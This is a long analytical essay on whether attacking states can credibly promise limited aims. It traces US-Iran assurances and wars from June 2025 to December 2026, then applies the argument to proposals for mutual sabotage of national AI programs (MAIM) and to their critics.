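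CBS News reported the private message almost at once. Ammon News' *US officials*, which relayed the story, reports that two senior Defense Department officials confirmed it. Levant News' *A U.S. Message to Tehran* adds that Trump had authorized his envoy Steve Witkoff to communicate with the Iranians, citing The Wall Street Journal. A private message can be more informative than a press conference, because a defense secretary on television may be trying to calm voters at home. But officials confirmed this message to reporters so quickly that they may have wanted Americans to hear it too.

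Trump's post on the afternoon of 22 June undercut both the message and Hegseth's briefing. Only the president could decide to widen the war, so Iranians had good reason to give his words more weight than Hegseth's. Boak and Pesoli thought it hard to tell whether he was taunting an adversary or moving toward a wider conflict. He had asked a rhetorical question, not announced a plan, and two days later he said he did not want regime change. But a government deciding that night whether to retaliate could not wait for his clarification.

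Iran also had a fresh reason to distrust American statements about timing. On Thursday 19 June the White House had suggested that Trump might take up to two weeks to choose between attacking and negotiating, but the bombers struck two days later. He may have meant to deceive Iran, or he may simply have decided early.

The United States' targets matched its stated aims. It hit only three nuclear sites, and Iran's Red Crescent reported no deaths at them. Israel's targets were much broader from the start, and they broadened further. On the first day, Israel bombed nuclear and missile sites and killed generals and nuclear scientists. It later hit fuel depots and the state broadcaster. On 23 June, in attacks that did nothing to delay a bomb, it struck the entrance of Evin prison, where Iran holds political prisoners, and the headquarters of the Basij, a militia that suppresses protests.

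Iran could not easily treat the Israeli campaign and the American strikes as separate wars. Israel said the American strikes were coordinated with its military, though the United States said no Israeli jets took part, according to PBS's *Hegseth and Caine hold Pentagon news briefing after U.S. strikes* (2025). President Masoud Pezeshkian of Iran called Washington the "main factor behind" the Israeli campaign. The one public sign that American aims were narrower than Israel's came earlier that week, when US officials told CBS that Trump opposed an Israeli plan to kill Khamenei.

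### Iran's reply at Al Udeid

On 23 June Iran fired 14 ballistic missiles at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar, the largest American base in the region. It warned Qatar and the United States beforehand, and American forces had already moved most of their aircraft away. Air defenses stopped nearly all the missiles, and nobody was hurt. Iran's Supreme National Security Council announced that it had used as many missiles as the Americans had used bombs, evidently counting the 14 bunker-busters. Iran was giving its own assurance of limited aims, much as it had after the killing of Soleimani in 2020.

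Trump called the attack weak and thanked Iran for giving notice of it. That evening he announced a ceasefire between Iran and Israel. Araghchi denied that there was a formal agreement, but said that Iran would stop if Israel did. Both sides fired again on 24 June, and Trump publicly told Israel to bring its pilots home. The fighting then ended, having lasted 12 days.

Rubio said on 22 June that no further operations were planned unless Iran attacked American interests. Iran then fired missiles at an American base, and the United States did not retaliate, probably because the missiles did so little harm. It was therefore more restrained than it had promised to be.

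Iran's leaders may have held back because they believed the assurance, or because they had no better choice. There is considerable support for the second explanation. Israel had killed many of their commanders and destroyed many of their missile launchers. In 2024, it had also killed most of the leaders of Hezbollah, Iran's most powerful ally, and Assad had fallen that December. A deadly attack on American troops would have brought back bombers that Iran's air defenses had failed to detect. In the earlier worked example, the target lost 40 by fighting. If it would lose 100 instead, absorbing the strike is at least as good as fighting, however little it trusts the attacker.

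However, Iran's conduct in 2026 shows that it still had options in 2025. In the later war it struck American and allied positions across the Gulf and closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil exports passed. It could have tried both in June 2025. Its parliament approved closing the strait, according to GMA News, but the top security body never gave the order. Iran's leaders took these steps, despite the danger, when they thought their survival was at stake. They must have seen some chance in 2025 that Washington would stop if they kept their reply small.

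That does not mean Iran trusted the United States for long. It rebuilt its missile force quickly after the war, and international inspectors left the country in July 2025. Iran's actions suggest that its leaders expected the bombing to stop that week but feared it would start again later, though there are no records of what they said to one another to confirm this. The private message may also have influenced them less than the pause in American bombing that followed it.

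### The attack of 28 February 2026

Protests over the economy began in Iran in December 2025, and in January 2026 the government killed thousands of people while suppressing the protests. That same month, American forces seized Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, and left the rest of his government in place. American and Iranian officials were negotiating over Iran's nuclear program when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February.

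Trump said the goals were to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, destroy its ballistic missiles and weaken its allied militias. He then told Iranians, "Take over your government. It will be yours to take," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump is rewriting the ‘you break it, you own it’ rule*. An Israeli airstrike killed Khamenei. Trump had campaigned in 2016 against "the reckless and costly policy of regime change." In the first days of the new war, a Washington Post poll found 52 percent of Americans against the strikes and 39 percent in favor.

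By Monday 2 March the administration was describing the war differently. Hegseth denied that it was "a so-called regime change war." Trump did not mention overthrowing the government in his remarks and stressed missiles that he said would soon be able to reach the United States. But the Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated in 2025 that Iran might have such a missile by 2035 if it chose to build one. Rubio said the United States had known Israel was about to attack, expected Iran to respond by hitting American forces, and struck first to reduce casualties.

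Hegseth's denial is defensible only under a narrow definition of regime change, one that requires occupying a country and installing a new system of government, as in Iraq after 2003. The United States was not attempting that. Trump told The New York Times that Venezuela, where the old officials had stayed in office under a new leader, was "the perfect scenario." But an Iranian official who had heard Trump's appeal on Saturday and learned of Khamenei's death would not have been much reassured by the distinction, especially after Hegseth said the regime had changed anyway.

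The choice of targets also counted against him. In June 2025 American forces hit only nuclear sites. In the first three days of the 2026 war, the attackers carried out more than a thousand airstrikes but left the main nuclear installations largely alone, concentrating on Iran's leaders, missiles and military command. Attacking missiles and command posts could serve either to disarm Iran or to overthrow its government, but killing the supreme leader fits an attempt to overthrow the government much better.

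American officials had an argument for attacking missiles first. Hegseth said that Iran was building conventional weapons to shield its plans for a nuclear bomb. A former intelligence official told The Philadelphia Inquirer that American spy agencies were concerned about how fast Iran was replacing the missiles it had lost in June. He called the moment a "sweet spot" because the regime might have stabilized a year later. But several officials with access to classified assessments said that Iran had made no sudden progress, and Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, saw no imminent threat to the United States.

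Trump was no clearer about when the war would end. He predicted that it would last four to five weeks, or longer. He also told an interviewer that he could either take over the country or stop within days and warn the Iranians that he might be back in a few years. The second option offered Iran little assurance, since it left open the possibility of another war.

Iran's response was far larger than in 2025. Chatham House's *Trump asked questions of Iran when he did not know the answers* (2026) describes Iran's approach as that of a government with "nothing to lose." Sullivan (2026) reports in *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?* that Iran had between 2,500 and 6,000 ballistic missiles before the war, and that about a month into it American sources thought a third of its arsenal was gone and another third probably damaged, destroyed or buried. Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded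 him, and the government did not collapse. Pakistan helped broker a ceasefire on 8 April, 39 days after the first strikes.

### Limited strikes and a broad promise, June 2026

The ceasefire was shaky, and in early June the United States attacked Iranian air defenses and radars. Senior American officials presented the attack as a limited warning, not the start of a new campaign, according to Raufoglu's *Limited Strikes, Larger Signal*. Iran could hardly tell from the targets whether this was true, because an air force planning to bomb for weeks would normally destroy air defenses and radars first. The United States had also gone from a limited raid to a much larger war within a year.

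By 11 June the two sides were exchanging heavier strikes, and a plane carrying Qatari mediators was stuck on the tarmac in Tehran. Trump threatened to strike Iran "VERY HARD" that night and to seize its oil and gas industry. According to a diplomat who spoke to Ahmed, Sewell and colleagues (2026) for *Mediators worked through threats and strikes to broker the US-Iran deal*, the emir of Qatar told Trump a deal was close and asked him to wait, and Trump canceled the strikes. The mediators, Qatar and Pakistan, could not punish either side, but the emir could reach Trump by telephone within hours.

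Pakistan announced an agreement on 14 June, and Trump and Pezeshkian signed it on 17 June. Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) gives its main terms. The two countries and their allies declared a permanent end to military operations, including in Lebanon. They pledged "not to initiate any war or military operation against each other" and to refrain from threatening force. Iran repeated that it would never develop nuclear weapons and agreed, at a minimum, to dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision. The United States promised to end all its sanctions. The two sides set an extendable 60-day deadline for negotiating a final nuclear agreement.

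On paper, the agreement was a far stronger assurance than any Washington had offered in June 2025, because the president had signed a promise about future conduct, while Hegseth had described a mission that was already over. Mojtaba Khamenei still sounded doubtful, saying he had given permission to sign although he had a "different view" of what the agreement should contain.

After the signing, the United States gave Iran some immediate benefits. On 22 June the Treasury waived sanctions on Iranian oil for 60 days, as Madhani, Keaten and colleagues (2026) report in *Vance says talks with Iranian officials set 'good foundation' for a deal*. On the same day Trump said that the two countries would have no trouble "as long as they respect us." This condition was too vague for Iran to know how to meet it.

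The truce lasted about two weeks. The United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two vessels in the Strait of Hormuz and struck back. Araghchi later said that Washington had ended the agreement by violating an important provision, according to the Hindi-language newspaper Amar Ujala (2026). The agreement's wording made such a dispute likely, because a country that has promised not to initiate an attack can call its next attack a response. The agreement also left Iran and Oman to work out how to run the strait, so the United States and Iran had never settled the issue they began fighting over.

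The negotiators had tried to prevent this by creating a deconfliction cell to help enforce the ceasefire, according to AFP's *Iran, US agree roadmap to final deal within 60 days* (2026). The American communication line to Russian forces in Syria had served two militaries that both wanted to avoid a clash, but in the strait Iran wanted to control which ships passed and the United States wanted to stop it from doing so. Better communication could not remove that conflict. Negotiators met again in Doha on 30 June and 1 July despite the strikes.

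### Iran's demand for guarantees

After the June agreement collapsed, Iranian officials began asking for a stronger guarantee than a signed agreement. *Without a binding 'no aggression, no threat' US guarantee, no war-ending deal* (2026), a commentary published by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, argued in August that any deal without an enforceable American commitment would bring only a pause before more fighting. By the end of that month, Trump had reportedly lost interest in reviving the June terms and preferred economic pressure. The US Navy was blockading Iranian ports, and Iran was still restricting traffic through the strait.

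In September Iran sent Washington a seven-day plan through Qatar and later shortened the timetable to two days. According to Yeni Şafak's *Araghchi*, the United States would first lift its blockade and sanctions, and Iran would reopen the strait to commercial ships within 48 hours. Negotiations over a final agreement would follow. Iran's wider demands include the release of its frozen money, an end to fighting on all fronts and a formal declaration that the war is over, according to *Iran's two-day peace proposal still on the table, says Foreign Minister Araghchi*.

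The order of these steps suggests that Iran now relied little on promises. It would receive something before giving anything up, and in June 2026 it had learned that a signed pledge might last only two weeks. Lifting a blockade is weak evidence of American intentions, because a navy can restore it within days. Money that Iran could spend on missiles is better evidence, because it is harder to take back. Iran's best protection against being cheated is its ability to close the strait again.

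Nobody has explained how a guarantee could be enforced against the United States. The Security Council could endorse one, but Washington can veto any measure to punish a breach. Russia and China might act as guarantors, but they condemned the June 2025 attack and did nothing to stop it. In November, Araghchi asked what use an agreement would be "if it is violated two months later and war resumes" (Hindustan Times, *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*). He refused to send Iran's highly enriched uranium abroad. Keeping it gives Iran some insurance, but also gives the United States and Israel a reason to attack again.

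Washington wanted a guarantee too, and insisted that Iran commit in writing to eliminate the uranium and never resume enrichment. Each government was therefore asking the other to give up its main means of protection or pressure in return for a promise. In November Trump said that the Iranians wanted a deal, but not one he found acceptable, according to Mediafax's *Ministrul de Externe al Iranului spune că vrea să pună capăt războiului*. The uranium was probably a bigger obstacle than the two days between American and Iranian steps in Araghchi's plan.

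Late that month Trump also said that if the United States attacked, it would certainly hit Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site near Natanz, and that it could tell the Iranians so because they could do nothing about it. Sky News Arabia's *عراقجي* reports this remark and his comment that the United States had seen no real activity there. Iran could not move the mountain, so the warning would do little to hinder an attack. It also revealed little about his aims, since he named one place he would bomb without saying he would bomb nothing else. In the same week he told American troops that victory would come whenever he wanted it.

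At the beginning of December 2026 the United States and Iran were still in a standoff. A month earlier, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026) had reported Trump's clearest sign yet that diplomacy might avert another major escalation. But on 29 November Araghchi said there was nothing new to report. On 1 December a Qatari official spoke only of efforts to revive the talks, according to *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (The Times of Israel, 2026). Israel had just accused Iran of developing chemical weapons, and Araghchi accused Israel of trying to drag the United States back into war.

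On 4 December Vance met Qatari and Emirati officials to make sure both governments were giving Tehran the same account of the American position, according to Hindustan Times' *JD Vance meets Qatari, Emirati officials as US seeks unified message* (2026), which cites Axios. Iran's main complaint was about what the United States had done after earlier messages, though clearer ones might still prevent misunderstandings. Pezeshkian said that day that "those who claim to be in favour of dialogue attacked us three times," but added that Iran was still ready to talk.

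### Whether the assurance of 2025 was false

Iranians who think the Americans lied in June 2025 can point to the decoy bombers, the strikes that came two days after Trump gave himself two weeks to decide, his post about regime change, and the later war. These facts show that the administration was willing to mislead Iran about an attack and that Trump was at least open to the Iranian government's fall. They are weaker evidence that he was already planning in June to bring it down.

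American conduct in June 2025 is hard to explain if Trump was already trying to overthrow Iran's government. Israel was killing Iran's commanders, Iranian air defenses had not fired at the American bombers, and Iran's attack on Al Udeid gave Washington an excuse to continue. An attacker with that aim would probably have used the chance. Instead, Trump stopped, pressed Israel to stop, and left Iran eight months to rebuild its missiles. He might have been waiting for a better moment, but nobody in June could have counted on the mass protests that began in December.

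A later change of aims fits these events better. Trump opposed killing Khamenei in June 2025, but in February 2026 he went to war alongside Israel in an operation that killed Khamenei. In between, the protests had made the Iranian government look weak, the seizure of Maduro had made removing a leader look easy, and the June 2025 raid had done very little harm to the United States. Iran's missile program was also recovering. Defenders of the second war can therefore argue that Washington was responding to new facts, some of which were Iran's own doing. This explanation rests on timing and public remarks, and internal records might show that some officials had wanted to overthrow the government all along.

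The American statements of June 2025 may also have been true without promising anything about 2026. Hegseth spoke of "this mission." Rubio said there were no operations planned "right now," and added that the United States had other targets it could hit. Even the private message described only current plans. Trump had warned that future attacks would be far greater unless Iran made peace, and from Washington's point of view Iran had not done so, because it never gave up enrichment.

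This narrow interpretation fits the wording best and is compatible with a later change of aims. Together, these two explanations account for most of what is known, including the eight-month pause. A deliberate lie about American plans is the least likely of the three explanations. But an assurance that covered only one night's operation would be much less useful to Iran, which could believe it fully and still need to prepare for the next war.

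Israel's case is different because it gave Iran little assurance that its aims were limited. Netanyahu said within days that the war might bring down the regime, and said only that this was not a formal Israeli goal. If Rubio's account of February 2026 is accurate, the United States entered that war partly because Israel was going to attack anyway. An American promise of restraint would then have depended on Israel's willingness to go along with it, which is the danger Pauly sees in a coercer's partners.

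### Why the bargaining failed

Pauly discussed the war a week after it began, in Brown University's *A nuclear security scholar’s take on recent military actions in Iran* (2026). He called the American strikes of 2025 limited and aimed specifically at nuclear infrastructure, but said the new war looked like "a regime change operation from the air." He expected it to fail, and warned that a surviving government might conclude that it should have built a bomb sooner. In November Araghchi said that Iran's official nuclear policy had not changed, though experts were still debating it.

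Pauly blamed the failure of diplomacy on the neglect of coercive assurance, which he said had taken up much of the negotiating before the 2015 agreement. In his view, the Trump administration "seems not to have learned these lessons" and chose war when it could not get a better deal. Iran's demands since the summer of 2026 fit his argument well, because its leaders keep asking whether concessions would prevent another attack. But they would have reason to ask even if this were not their main concern, since asking for guarantees sounds better than refusing to give up uranium.

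*Why Deterrence and Compellence Failed Against Iran*, an analysis published by the Brazilian research institute CEBRI, instead attributes the failure to unclear and incompatible objectives. American officials variously described the aim as containing the nuclear program, changing the regime or reducing Iran's influence in the region, and Trump wrongly concluded from Venezuela that a small use of force could quickly transform a government. The article also faults his shifting public statements and the weakness of the institutions that might have restrained him. It suggests that successful compellence would have required clearer objectives and a longer, more demanding American commitment.

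In both explanations, confusion about American aims is harmful, but the implied remedies differ. More troops and a longer commitment would make American threats more believable, but by Pauly's reasoning they would not be enough and might do harm. Chatham House puts more weight on Trump's own wishes, arguing that he was attached to regime change for ideological reasons. If so, a better-designed promise would have been insincere, and Iran would have been right to reject it.

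Another possible explanation is the size of the American demand. The United States wanted Iran to stop enriching uranium altogether, which the 2015 agreement had not required. Iran might have refused that even if it had been certain that no attack would follow. The June 2026 memorandum is some evidence for this, because Iran signed it when the United States postponed the question of enrichment and offered an end to sanctions and help with a $300 billion reconstruction fund. But the memorandum also contained the mutual promise not to attack, so Iran's signature does not show whether the smaller demand, the money or the promise mattered most.

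## Whether a state could be persuaded that its AI program faces only delay

The American bombing of Iran in June 2025 could set back its nuclear program without destroying what Iranian scientists knew. Some writers on artificial intelligence expect powerful states to attack one another's AI programs, also to delay them. The attacker would want its target to accept losing months or years of work without starting a wider war, so it would have to persuade the target that it wanted only delay.

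### The proposal for mutual sabotage

The best-known version of this idea appears in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who was then running Scale AI. By superintelligence they mean AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that a state with sole possession of it could dominate every other state, or could lose control of it and endanger them all. Rivals would therefore sabotage any attempt to gain sole possession before it succeeded. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

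Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly severe attacks. It starts with spying and covert sabotage, such as tampering with an AI model's training, the long computation in which it learns from data. Next come open cyberattacks, then physical strikes on data centers, and finally threats to targets unrelated to AI. They want governments to discuss the ladder in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for something worse. They also propose inspections of AI projects and raise the idea of a joint off-switch.

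Discussing the ladder would reduce the danger, identified by Talmadge and Acton, that a government misreads a limited attack as the start of a larger one. But it would also remind the target that worse attacks may follow. In their chapter on deterrence, Hendrycks and colleagues explain how a state can make its readiness to sabotage known, but not how, after damaging a rival's program, it would convince the rival that the sabotage was over. They present inspection mainly as a way for a state to decide whether it needs to attack. The target would learn about the attacker's plans from inspections only if the attacker opened its own facilities too.

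### What critics at RAND, MIRI and IAPS dispute

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), of the American research institute RAND, responded the same month in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They doubted that the threat would deter anyone, because a state that halted its own program would lose about as much as if a rival had wrecked it.

A believable promise that the halt would be temporary could change that calculation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the target would lose 50 if its program were wrecked, and that sabotage has a 70 percent chance of succeeding. The target's expected loss from defiance is then 35, so it would defy a demand to halt for good, which would mean a loss of 50. If the attacker promises to let it restart in two years, the target loses only 20 by halting if the attacker keeps its word, and 50 if it does not. The target should comply only if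 it thinks the promise is more likely than not to be kept. If sabotage were less likely to succeed, the target would need more confidence in the promise before complying.

Michael Mazarr, one of the three, adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026) that the attacker would have to hit hundreds of sites in the other country, which he thinks neither the United States nor China could do without nuclear weapons. He also doubts that either could learn enough about the other's progress to know when to strike. If so, the target could infer little from the timing of an attack. An attacker with limited aims might strike early out of ignorance, and the target might take this as proof that the attacker had wanted a pretext.

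In April 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers advocate an international halt to the development of superintelligence, published another critique, *Refining MAIM*. It presents the views of its author, David Abecassis, rather than the institute's. He argues that sabotage would probably only slow a rival down, because developers watch training closely and can go back to a saved copy of the model when something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. Abecassis also describes tabletop exercises in which players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects kept advancing, though more slowly. He admits that the sample is small.

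Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nothing in AI development resembles a nuclear missile launch, which every government would recognize and know how to answer. A state could approach superintelligence in steps too small to justify an attack. They also note that the owners of a destroyed data center could rebuild it or train their model elsewhere.

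In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney later tried to put numbers on the dispute. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage. If that happens too, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these come to about 25 percent. The figure is rough, partly because, as he acknowledges, China would be less likely to attack if it expected the Americans to hit back. The Americans' choice would also depend heavily on what they thought China wanted, which he does not estimate separately.

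### The reply of September 2025

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer these critics by arguing that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence itself, since frightened states would consider attacking even if nobody had proposed MAIM. Discussing the ladder and introducing inspections would at least make those states' behavior more predictable. They also say that critics rely too much on the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Under MAIM, a state disables a project that it regards as an imminent threat, rather than retaliating for an attack.

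Some answers to objections against MAIM as a threat make an assurance harder to give. Hendrycks and Khoja argue, for example, that sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who carried it out. That may be true, but a promise to stop depends on the target knowing who is responsible. If a training run fails two months after the attacker has declared its campaign over, the cause might be a software error, a third country or a broken promise. The attacker would find it hard to prove that it had kept its word, and could deny responsibility if it had not.

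They also say that if a state hardens its AI facilities against attack and refuses to negotiate after early sabotage, its rivals will have ample confirmation of its "belligerent intentions." But a state that simply disbelieved the attacker's promise would also have good reason to harden its facilities. By this standard, its rivals would treat its caution as evidence of belligerence and might attack again.

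Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear program by force. The June 2025 strikes still looked like a limited raid at the time, but five months after they wrote, the United States and Israel were at war with Iran. A government whose data centers had just been hit could reasonably cite the same comparison as a reason not to believe the attacker.

### Why the target might not believe in delay

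Suppose that China had wrecked several American data centers and told Washington that it wanted only three years to negotiate rules for superintelligence. American leaders could reason that China would have to keep attacking to get three years, and that China's own AI would advance in the meantime, giving it a lead that it could not hand back. They might not be able to tell how large that lead had become. Once far ahead, China might also want much more than it did when it first attacked. Each step of this reasoning can be challenged, but if all of it is right, American leaders should not believe the promise even if China means it.

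If the critics are right that sabotage does not last, the attacker would have to repeat it. If each attack delays the program by nine months, a three-year delay takes four attacks. After the second or third, the target would find it hard to tell whether the campaign had a planned end. The attacks would probably also become less effective as the target dispersed its equipment. If each caused only two-thirds as much delay as the one before, the first three would add nine, six and four months, and the total would never exceed 27 months however many attacks followed. To reach three years, the attacker would have to hit something else, such as power stations or chip factories, which would break any promise about the extent of its attacks.

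But an attacker may not need to keep bombing. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a powerful state could cut off a rival's supply of the most advanced AI hardware for months or even years, because the supply chains are easy to disrupt. More important, one attack might be enough to start negotiations, and an agreement could provide the rest of the delay. The attacker would then be using coercion as well as brute force, and would promise to stop if the target stops. This is a better plan for an attacker with limited aims, but the target has to believe the attacker before the attacker gets most of what it wants.

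Whether the attacker would gain a lead depends on how far along each program was at the start. If they were level, four nine-month delays would put the attacker three years ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja worry most about what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human help. A state that achieved this could leave its rivals far behind, so even a nine-month lead might matter a great deal.

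However, the state with the most reason to attack is usually the one that is behind. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States when they wrote. On that estimate, a six-month delay to the American program would have left the two countries level, and a nine-month delay would have put China three months ahead. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI because it cannot otherwise compete. Russia could attack repeatedly without taking the lead, so a claim that it was not seeking dominance through AI would be easier to believe.

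An attacker could also hand back its lead. It could stop its own work until the target caught up, or even give the target a copy of its best model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. Few governments would want to do either, but refusing would be a choice, and the target could learn something from it.

The target's ability to observe the attacker's AI program is also a matter of degree. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the data centers used for the most advanced AI are so large and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground, and security at most AI companies is lax enough for foreign spies to learn a good deal. But Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the MAIM proposal assumes. One reason, which Abecassis gives in the MIRI essay,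 is that developers can greatly improve a model after its main training has ended, sometimes in ways they did not foresee. A satellite could therefore show the target that the attacker had built no new data centers, which would put a rough limit on its progress, but not whether AI research in the existing ones had been automated.

The fear that a larger lead would widen the attacker's aims is the commitment problem Fearon described, with AI as the source of the shift in power. Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do before achieving dominance that would bind it afterwards, when other countries could no longer pressure it. He adds that a dominant state might weaken a rival while it had the chance, so that the rival could never catch up. But he also says it might hold back, because a confrontation would divert resources from economic growth and end profitable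 trade, and a few surviving nuclear weapons could still destroy some of its cities.

Mazarr challenges the idea of a decisive lead. He expects superintelligence to emerge through a thousand small steps and to reach some fields long before others, so that no single moment would give one country complete control. If he is right, the target has much less to fear from falling behind for a while. But an attacker could not easily use his argument to reassure the target, because it attacked believing that a lead in AI could be decisive. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that Russia would not be reassured by American promises to use a superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. By the same reasoning, if China bombed American data centers, Washington would not be reassured by a Chinese promise never to misuse its own AI.

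Despite these objections, the promise is not always believable. It is least believable when the attacker's AI program is level with or ahead of the target's and continues after the attack. An attacker that was behind, struck once and stopped its own AI work would be much more likely to be believed.

### A promise of survival and a promise of recovery

A state that attacks another's AI program may have to promise both that it will not go on to destroy or overthrow the target's government and that it will eventually let the program recover. When both states have nuclear weapons, the target has strong reason to believe the first promise even if it does not trust the attacker. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) explains that each superpower in the Cold War could expect the other to destroy it in return if it attacked. Iran did not have this protection in 2025.

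Even so, the target would have to interpret the attack correctly in its first hours. Delaney notes that China does not seem able to launch its long-range missiles at the United States in a way that Americans would recognize as non-nuclear. Washington would receive any promise that the missiles carried conventional explosives while it was deciding whether to launch its own. He also warns that AI facilities are so closely connected with economic and military power that an attack on them might look more threatening than the attacker intended. For those who prefer sabotage to an unrestrained race, he suggests, among other things, building data centers far from important military and civilian sites.

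The promise to let the program recover has much weaker support. A government would hardly risk its own cities to avenge a data center. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, but an attacker could break the promise in much smaller ways, such as delaying a shipment of chips, bribing an engineer or spoiling one training run. It could hold back a rival through a series of such acts, each too small to justify retaliation, much as critics of MAIM worry that a state could approach superintelligence in steps too small to justify an attack.

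The target could retaliate by sabotaging the attacker's AI. That threat makes the promise of recovery somewhat more credible, as long as the attacker has a valuable program and the target can still reach it. Abecassis's tabletop exercises suggest that both programs would usually end up slower. But the threat would do little to deter a state with little AI to lose. Russia could more easily convince Washington that it was not trying to win the AI race, yet Washington would have fewer Russian data centers to hit if Russia kept attacking.

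If the attacker breaks its promise to let the target's AI program recover, its promise to let the target survive might in time weaken too. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a state with sole control of superintelligence might be able to undermine nuclear deterrence completely. Delaney considers this very difficult, perhaps even for an early superintelligence, because a government can isolate its nuclear command systems from outside networks and an attempt to disable its whole arsenal would probably leave dozens of warheads usable. If Delaney is right, the target can lose some years of AI research and still deter the attacker from destroying it. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right, the target's leaders may think that their survival depends on recovering quickly, and a promise that covers only survival will not satisfy them.

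Delaney suggests one way for the United States to support a promise that other governments would survive its dominance. It could instruct its AI systems never to help overthrow a foreign government, and to block any attempt to build a new system without that rule. He doubts that Washington would restrict itself this much. Other governments would also need to confirm that the rule worked and that no American system lacked it.

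### What could support a promise of recovery

The table compares five steps an attacker could take to make its promise more believable. A useful step requires little sacrifice from an attacker that wants only delay but a great deal from one that wants dominance.

| Step by the attacker | What an attacker seeking dominance would lose | What the target would have to check | Whether the means exist |
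|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing its own AI development | The lead it hoped to gain | That advanced development has stopped everywhere, including at secret sites | Only in part, through satellites and spies |
| Opening its computing facilities to inspectors | Secrecy about its progress and the location of its equipment | That the declared sites are doing what the attacker claims, and that there are no others | Researchers have proposed methods, but these are at an early stage |
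| Publishing its conditions for striking and stopping | Very little, unless others can see it break them | Whether the conditions have been met, and who is behind any later sabotage | A government could publish them at once, but tracing sabotage is unreliable |
| Accepting an outside guarantor | Whatever the guarantor could take from it | That the guarantor can detect a breach and would act | No obvious candidate |
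| Sharing the benefits of its AI | Little if it can withdraw them, much more if it cannot | That the attacker is not keeping something far better for itself | Remote access is feasible, but safe ways of sharing more are not settled |

An attacker can address the target's main fear most directly by pausing its own AI program too. If it only wanted time to negotiate, it would give up some commercial benefits, but if it wanted dominance, it would give up the advantage it attacked to gain. Delaney thinks a China worried enough about superintelligence to sabotage American projects would probably also accept limits on its own projects if the United States slowed down in return. He expects the Americans would escalate if China attacked while racing ahead.

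The pause would have to last longer than the attack, because the attacker's computers would still be intact. Suppose the target needs nine months to rebuild. An attacker that pauses for three months and then resumes gains a lead of six months. If it claims to pause for all nine months but works at half speed, it gains four and a half months. The target therefore needs a way to detect cheating early, and some reason to expect that the attacker will not restart before the repairs are finished. The attacker's government would also have to control its companies. In the United States, as Delaney notes, private firms make many of the important decisions about AI.

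American skeptics already expect China to cheat on such a bargain. An article published by the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP) argues that China knows it is behind in the most capable models and the hardware to run them, and would gain by slowing everyone else while it tried to speed up. Being behind could also give China an honest interest in a pause, but the incentive to cheat means that an unverified offer would carry little weight. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose halting dangerous advances while keeping current, safe uses of AI available. That would reduce what an honest state gives up by pausing, but not what a state would give up if it wanted superintelligence first.

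Inspections could make an attacker's promise to pause its own AI program believable. Hendrycks and Khoja mention checks on the location of AI hardware and AI-assisted inspections of data centers, and in September 2025 they called the work on such methods early but promising. An attacker that let inspectors in would also reveal where its equipment was, so the target could retaliate more effectively if the attacker broke its promise. That exposure helps make the inspections convincing, but it also gives an honest attacker a reason to refuse them. The off-switch that Hendrycks and colleagues mention would have a similar effect if the target could use it to stop the attacker's program.

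Inspectors might still miss dangerous AI work. The NIPP article argues that AI is a general-purpose technology and does not suit arms control, which relies on counting weapons and capping their number. A data center can run a hospital's software one week and train a dangerous model the next. Abecassis therefore proposes setting limits much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers, where outsiders can see more. This would delay some of AI's benefits.

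He also finds the MAIM proposal circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections, but a state needs something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat. An attacker that has already struck might avoid this problem by inviting inspectors to its own facilities first. Giving up something valuable before receiving anything in return is better evidence of limited aims than demanding that both sides admit inspectors at the same time.

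Publishing the conditions for an attack is the easiest of the five steps and the least informative. Hendrycks and Khoja offer one condition, which is that a rival is using a huge fleet of AI systems to design the next generation without human help. They do not think every condition needs to be this clear. They note that American generals have never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and that nobody has tried to find out.

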